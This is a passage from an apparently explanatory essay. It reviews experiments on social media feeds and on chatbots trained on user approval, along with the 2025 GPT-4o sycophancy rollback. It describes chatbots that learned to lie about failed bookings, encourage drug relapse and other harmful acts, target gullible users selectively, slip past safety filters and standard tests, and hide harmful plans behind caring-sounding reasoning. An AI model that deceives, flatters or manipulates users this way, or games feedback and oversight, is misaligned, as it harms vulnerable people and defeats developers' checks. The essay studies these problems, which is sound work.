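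## Experiments on real social media feeds

Simulated users respond to a recommender in whatever way the simulation's designers specify. To find out how real people respond, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare them with users whose feeds stay the same. These experiments bear on three separate claims: that ranking affects people, that the effect persists, and that an optimiser learned to produce the effect because it improves the optimiser's score on its objective. A survey at the end of an experiment can show that ranking affects people. To show that the effect persists, researchers have to survey them again after their feeds return to normal. Whether an optimiser learned to cause the effect depends on how the recommender was trained, so user surveys alone can't show this.

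Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the opposing one. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which compare a change with how much people typically differ from one another.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

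*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Their polarisation did not change significantly over three months. According to a summary by IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on polarisation.

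Turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its earlier effects on users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed before the study. Within this group, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.12 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political views. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or party identification.

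The accounts that people follow may explain the asymmetry. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, and users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those activists still appear if the user returns to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated what a chronological feed would have contained for each user at the end of the study. In these estimated feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60 percent) higher for users who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

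This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm has a lasting effect on what people see, but less direct evidence that it has a lasting effect on their opinions. The newly exposed users were still using the algorithmic feed when they took the final survey, and nobody switched them back to see whether their views reverted. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

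### Changing how hostile the feed is

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostile political content people saw in their algorithmic feeds on X. They had a language model score political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. A browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and inserted more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

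Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than the control group did (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the two results support each other because they came from separate randomised groups. Northeastern University also reports changes of about two degrees in each direction for the version that *Science* published in 2025. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

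The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether the effects lasted. Some effects had already faded by then. In short surveys placed inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the groups' emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives meant to encourage constructive content. Across the five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has widened in the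 United States every two and a half years.

Two of the alternatives individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarisation. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage, which reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD. The other added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum, which reduced it by 0.044 SD. There was no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

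Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so a result that only just passes the usual threshold is weaker evidence than if it were the only one. However, all five alternatives moved the index in the same direction. Many people also dropped out. The extension was installed by 17,095 people, but the last survey received only 3,739 responses, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. They think six months was long enough for people to adjust to the new rankings, which they say usually takes about three months. That suggests the effect would continue for as long as the ranking did. The last survey took place before the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the effect would outlast the ranking.

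### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest they were evenly split.

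The one-sided recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their policy views. Liu and colleagues measured these views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. Only two groups' views changed significantly, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05 to the right.

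The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which each video is more extreme than the last. It assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views. The real recommendations that Liu and colleagues had collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme, although the team collected them without using any personal viewing history.

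The experiments give good reason to doubt that a short session of one-sided recommendations changes most people's views. But the treatment was mild, and sessions averaged 23 minutes. One-sided recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person chose at most four videos, so the increase was less than half a video per person. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

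### How null and positive results can both be right

Some of the disagreement is about the size of the effect. The chronological-feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram could reliably detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.032 SD or more. Stray and colleagues found a smaller average effect, so if the chronological feed had changed polarisation by the same amount, the experiments could easily have missed it.

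The treatments also differ in what they change. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, users saw more political content but less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to polarise people. An outside researcher, commenting for Spain's Science Media Centre, argued that this difference reconciles the evidence, since interventions that adjust ideological exposure often do little while those that target animosity have a measurable effect. The researcher also warned against generalising from a heated election season and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

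The University of St.Gallen's summary of the experiment on X's algorithm suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities take much longer. A study that measured only party identification would have missed the effect on views about Trump or Ukraine. If people started using an algorithmic feed years before a study, the algorithm may also have had its main effect then, by leading them to follow certain accounts, and they would still follow those accounts after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the null results on Facebook and Instagram, but nobody has tested it there.

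A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 2 percent of its users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for any of these studies to detect reliably. On X, the political effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups with confidence.

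Finally, all these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with millions of users. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might change what they post to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the effects of their rankings.

### Whether changing people pays

An optimiser can learn to change people only if the change earns it more reward. The same experiments recorded how each change to the feed affected people's use of the platform:

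| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of algorithmic, on Facebook and Instagram | Substantially less time |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic instead of chronological, on X | Engagement up by 0.14 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts, on X | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings that promote constructive content | Facebook down by 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down by 0.2, X up by 0.32 |
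| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | 7.3 minutes longer in one group, 4.9 minutes shorter in another |

The platforms' algorithms clearly hold people's attention better than a chronological feed, but it is much less clear that they do so by making people hostile. On X, people spent slightly more time under the rankings that reduced polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

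None of these figures isolates the reward gained by changing the user. People may spend more time on an algorithmic feed because it suits tastes they already have. We could work out how many of the invented reader's clicks came from her new taste for outrage because we knew what she would have clicked without it. An experiment could estimate the equivalent figure by giving everyone the same feed afterwards and comparing engagement between the groups, but none of these experiments did.

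### Engagement and what users say they want

A recommender can also promote divisive posts without changing anyone's preferences, if people react to posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested for this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

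The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility to the user's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). Users also said the algorithm's political tweets left them feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17 SD). They valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 SD) but its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD).

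The result for political tweets looks like specification gaming. The algorithm ranks tweets by predicted reactions, which are a poor proxy for what people say they want to read. The result is not evidence of preference tampering, because the study surveyed each user's tweets at one point in time and didn't measure whether users' preferences had changed.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by users' answers. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A ranking based on stated preferences, like the score for satisfied reading in the invented example, would not protect against a recommender that changes those preferences.

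The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline because it depends on whom people follow, and Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm influences this over time. The later experiment on X suggests that the influence can be large. If so, Milli and colleagues' comparison probably understates how much the algorithm has changed what people see.

### What platforms train their recommenders to do

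According to published descriptions, social media ranking algorithms mostly predict users' immediate reactions to posts. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, such as replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli and colleagues. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it. A system that orders posts by such predictions is myopic, meaning that it doesn't consider how a post might affect the user's later behavior.

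In 2019, Google researchers described two recommenders trained by reinforcement learning that they had tested on live YouTube traffic. One, SlateQ, scored a video by the engagement likely to follow over time as well as by the immediate response. The researchers judged both systems by engagement, which doesn't show whether users' tastes had changed.

Also in 2019, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues explained in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* why such training is difficult. When users change slowly, a single recommendation affects them so little that a learner can hardly detect its long-term value. They proposed repeating the same kind of recommendation for longer, so that the effects add up. A method that would help a recommender learn to build users' satisfaction in this way could equally help it learn to change their tastes.

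In more recent systems, developers also consider long-term engagement when choosing between versions. Platforms commonly use live tests to find rankings that bring users back, as in the YouTube system that Wang and colleagues described. This outer loop of testing could reveal an incentive to change users. But if people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, a two-week test will miss most of the benefit of changing them.

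### Testing whether a recommender learned to change people

No published experiment appears to have trained recommenders with different horizons and compared their effects on real users' later preferences. A platform could train several recommenders on the same data and with the same reward, including a myopic one and one with a long horizon, and randomly assign users to them for some months.

Those two would not be enough, because a recommender with a long horizon also learns harmless things, such as to stop repeating a kind of video before people get bored with it. A third recommender should therefore plan equally far ahead but use a path-specific objective that treats users' tastes as delicate. It could then substitute for the comparison policy in Evans and Kasirzadeh's counterfactual test.

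At the end, everybody would receive the same feed for several weeks and answer surveys about what they want to see. Suppose users of the ordinary long-horizon recommender had developed different tastes from users of the path-specific one, and those tastes made them engage more with the shared feed. That would be strong evidence that the ordinary recommender had learned to change users' tastes because doing so increased engagement. The evidence would be stronger if its records showed that it gave up clicks early on, as the simulated news recommender did. The platform would have to repeat the training several times and avoid using long-term engagement to choose between versions.

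Such an experiment would need about 21,500 users in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 SD at the usual 5 percent threshold, or somewhat fewer if it also surveyed them at the start. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions of less than half an hour, so outside researchers would struggle to recruit that many without a platform's help. The experiment would also deliberately expose some users to a recommender that might manipulate them, and they would have to consent without learning enough to change how they behave.

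## Language models trained on simulated user approval

Testing whether a recommender had learned to change people would require tens of thousands of volunteers. With chatbots, researchers can run an easier test by having a second language model play the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to earn high ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to lie, to agree with almost anything and to encourage dangerous behaviour when this raised their ratings, even if only 2 percent of the users rewarded it. Most of this behaviour is closer to specification gaming than to preference tampering, because the simulated users' preferences stayed the same.

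### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Ratings from users cost nothing and could help a chatbot suit each person better, but they mostly come as a thumbs up or thumbs down for a single reply. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad, without needing comparisons between two replies to the same message.

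In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with a language model that played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. KTO then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs down. They repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

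The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for 28 sub-environments, each on one topic such as gambling or hotel reservations. These belonged to four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and rates one reply.
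- In booking assistance, a user asks for a ticket, a table or a room. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error message.
- In advice on actions, a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. After the chatbot's reply, the simulation determines whether she does it, and the conversation continues.
- In political questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that give away her own, and rates one reply.

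At first, all the therapy users were "gameable", which is the researchers' term for users whom a chatbot can influence to give good ratings by harmful means. Average ratings rose in every setting:

| Setting | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

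Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all cases, apart from some of its advice on actions. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four settings. It told a chef recovering from a heroin overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a couple that it had booked their anniversary table, although the reservation system was down. It told a transplant patient who was tempted to skip a dose of immunosuppressants that one dose wouldn't make a huge difference, and it praised Stalin to a user who wondered whether politics sometimes requires violence.

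This behavior sometimes carried over to settings the chatbot hadn't trained on. A chatbot trained only on giving advice about actions also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. But a chatbot trained on bookings scored 3.87 with gameable therapy users, slightly worse than before its training.

### What each behaviour exploits

The lie about the restaurant table works because the user can't see whether the model booked one. She wants a table throughout, and she gives a high rating because she believes she has one. This is input tampering, like the fake diamonds in the gridworld. The developer could remove the reward for it by checking the booking system, or by asking for the rating after the date of the meal.

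A chatbot that agrees with users in therapy talk and politics exploits a preference they already have. Williams and colleagues wrote these preferences into the instructions for the rating model. One example is a gameable user with a spending problem who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The conversation ends after the simulated user rates one reply, so the chatbot could gain nothing by changing what the user wants. If real users became more attached to their habits after such replies, that would be a side effect of the training.

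Advice on actions is different because the reward depends partly on what the user does. GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to take the action after reading the reply. If she takes it, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and her good mood can raise her later ratings. This creates an influence incentive, since some of the reward would disappear if the chatbot's reply couldn't change her decision. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

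The behaviour comes close to preference tampering but isn't clearly a case of it, because a changed decision doesn't necessarily reflect a changed preference. The patient who skips a dose may care about her new organ as much as before but be mistaken about the danger. The rating model is also instructed to judge replies by how the user feels, and that standard never changes.

Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for all four settings. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values, although they accept that one could also describe their results mathematically as tampering.

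### Two users in a hundred

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate honest advice higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Gameable users still rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded replies that discouraged it. The chatbot could see a profile of each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

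When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife sent the same message and differed only in their listed character traits. The chatbot offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his stress, but advised the gullible version to shout more often.

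The ratings show why training favoured telling users apart. The last column gives the average for a population with 2 percent gameable users, calculated from the other two:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2 percent gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

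If the chatbot had encouraged every user, average satisfaction would have fallen sharply. Targeting raised it by 0.39 points, with only 0.04 coming from the gameable users and the rest from users the chatbot was treating well. A developer who tracked the average would have seen a modest improvement.

In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the chatbot learned to target the gameable ones even when their profiles mentioned a preference for red over blue instead of gullibility. It learned this faster than with the original profiles. When there were no profiles and both types of user opened with the same message, the chatbot had to infer the type from the user's next message. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20 percent of those with the others, who had never rewarded such replies.

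*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the study, suggests that the number of gameable users in the data matters more than their share. If so, a large user base makes targeting easier to learn. If a company had a million rated conversations and only 0.1 percent came from gameable users, it would still have 1,000 such conversations. Paid annotators offer some protection, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

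### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding examples from two public datasets of safe and unsafe replies to every round of training. This had little effect, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and exclude harmful ones from the thumbs-up examples. They compared several versions, including one in which the judge followed a long list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

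In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful training examples, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers suspect that it generalised from small differences among the remaining examples. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get higher ratings, training can make the chatbot far more indulgent than any example in its data. If they are right, removing every harmful example would not be enough.

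In booking assistance and advice on actions, the judge missed subtler forms of influence. The filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was slightly worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a pass. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

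The filter may have moved the chatbot closer to preference tampering by blocking the lie. A user who no longer wants the pass won't mind that the chatbot failed to get one. But the reply also leaves out the error, and the rating model was instructed that users don't like errors, so the reply might have received the same rating even if she had still wanted to go just as much. The researchers didn't measure how much of the rating depended on a change in what she wanted.

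In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. As long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it means training still favors other forms that the judge is less likely to notice. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, which is small and cheap, might have caught the remarks about subtitles, but it would still have had to distinguish them from honest advice to a hesitant customer.

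### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

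| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

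The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of its users scored about the same as the original model, because the tests contained no profile of a gullible user to prompt the harmful replies. Scores for the chatbot trained to lie about bookings were also unchanged, since neither the quiz questions nor the unfinished sentences involved a failed booking. Adding safety data to the therapy-talk training improved all three scores and produced the lowest scores in the table for toxicity and for sycophancy in answers. The harmful behaviour remained largely intact, but a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

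A reader of the researchers' post suggested running the tests with each user's stored profile included. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour. It would also require access to the profiles, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

### What the chatbots wrote as reasons

To examine how a trained chatbot explained itself, Williams and colleagues also told one to plan each reply in a hidden scratchpad, which it hadn't used during training. It had been trained on therapy users, 10 percent of whom were gameable. One test user had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, it planned to present the drug as necessary for his job and to avoid mentioning the harm. When the profile described him as open to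 other ways of managing stress, it planned to remind him of the consequences of a relapse.

In its scratchpads, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because reinforcement learning (RL) had rewarded the advice and the chatbot then produced reasons for it. In an extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. The chatbot rarely stated openly that it was exploiting the user, although in one scratchpad it wrote that its motive was to keep control over the user's life.

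This is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. The researchers told it to keep asking why it had each goal, which may have produced some of the more dramatic answers, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its reply. The results are more useful as a warning about monitoring, because a developer who searched the scratchpads for malicious plans would mostly have found statements of concern for the user.

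### How much depends on the simulation

The experiments show that a model that had learned to avoid harmful ways of pleasing users can still learn them through a common kind of training. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward. Outside the simulations, booking tools usually work and risky decisions often turn out badly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give similar ratings. That seems plausible, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that real feedback can reward agreement.

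Simulated users also behave differently from people in longer conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more so. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so at its next turn, whereas with real people each side's sycophancy tended to increase the other's. A simulation could therefore overstate how easily a chatbot can win people over at the start and understate how much the two might reinforce each other's sycophancy later. This difference matters little in the therapy-talk and politics experiments, where users rate a single reply, but it matters more in any experiment on changing a user over many turns.

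Another limitation is that the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dates from 2024 and is far less capable than current chatbots. Harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't unique to one model. Newer models have had different safety training and may be harder to push into such behaviour, but they should also be better at recognising which users will reward it.

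Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They consider it a conservative guide to the effect on ordinary users, who are easier to exploit than outside annotators. Like the false booking, however, such deception exploits the limits of what people can check and doesn't require their preferences to change.

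### Competing for an audience

Later work replaced individual ratings with competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Success and dishonesty rose together:

| Audience | Gain for the model | Change in its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
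| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These results support the finding that training a model on an audience's approval can teach it to mislead without anyone asking it to. The gains were small compared with the increases in disinformation, though a large percentage increase can start from a low level. The results provide less evidence about preference tampering. Persuading people is part of a salesperson's or a candidate's task, so a change in what the audience chooses isn't in itself a sign of tampering. A voter who believes a false claim may also change her vote while still wanting the same things from a government.

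### Longer conversations

A chatbot that changed what a user wants would often need time to do it, and might get lower ratings at first, just as the simulated news recommender got fewer clicks. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as 10 turns, the training was unstable, and harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Their simulated users may instead have given little extra reward for slower manipulation, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

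Tests of finished chatbots have a similar gap. *CoMPASS* (2026) points out that most sycophancy tests consist of a single exchange, and instead measures how chatbots reinforce users' emotional attachment to them over many turns. It also cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026) in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion. That would be a change in beliefs, and it could happen whether or not the chatbot gained anything.

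Researchers could test for preference tampering more directly by adapting Evans and Kasirzadeh's comparison. They would train one chatbot on simulated users whose wishes change in response to the conversation, and another on users who start with the same wishes but never change them. If the first chatbot learned to give up early approval to make its users easier to please, and the second didn't, the first would have learned preference tampering. Williams and colleagues couldn't test for this with their simulated therapy users, whose wishes were fixed from the start.

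## Deployed chatbots and the people who use them

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. OpenAI used the same kind of feedback from real users in an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model flattered people too much. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model came to behave this way, but not whether it changed the people who used it. Evidence on that comes from experiments with people and from records of real conversations.

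### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of ideal replies and then by reinforcement learning, where several reward signals together score each reply. The signals include correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like the reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users.

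OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases memory also increased the sycophancy, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so in general. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

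Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

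The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some models earlier, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even if users liked the model.

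The update was a clear case of specification gaming because it pleased users with flattery while violating the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. The live test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same user approval that had rewarded the flattery in training.

There is no comparable evidence of preference tampering. OpenAI had ratings and usage figures, but it reported no survey of users' beliefs or wishes before and after the update. Users' existing preferences could also explain the ratings, since people who already enjoy agreement would approve of an agreeable model from the first reply.

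### Beliefs and judgements

One conversation with a flattering chatbot can affect how people see a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The endorsing chatbot endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants who talked to it rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

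The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves instead of flattery making them surer. Cheng and colleagues also measured judgements and intentions after a single interaction, so they can't show whether the effect lasted or whether anybody failed to apologise as a result.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advice from a standard chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, compared with having no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none before deciding.

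The standard chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without it. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but didn't push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3 percent of them predicted the opposite, that AI advice would drive people's choices apart.

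Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the facts and counterarguments in the replies, and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. This may work less well in a quarrel, where the chatbot has only one side's account and few independent facts to offer.

Chatbots that agree with users can also mislead them by limiting the evidence they see. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. Only 5.9 percent of people who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random examples that fitted it.

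The largest experiments concern deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

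These results show that developers can train models to change real people's attitudes more. They aren't evidence of preference tampering, because the researchers chose persuasion as the goal and no model discovered it as a way to earn approval. A lasting change of belief also isn't necessarily manipulation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which most people would consider an improvement.

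### Mood, attachment and reliance

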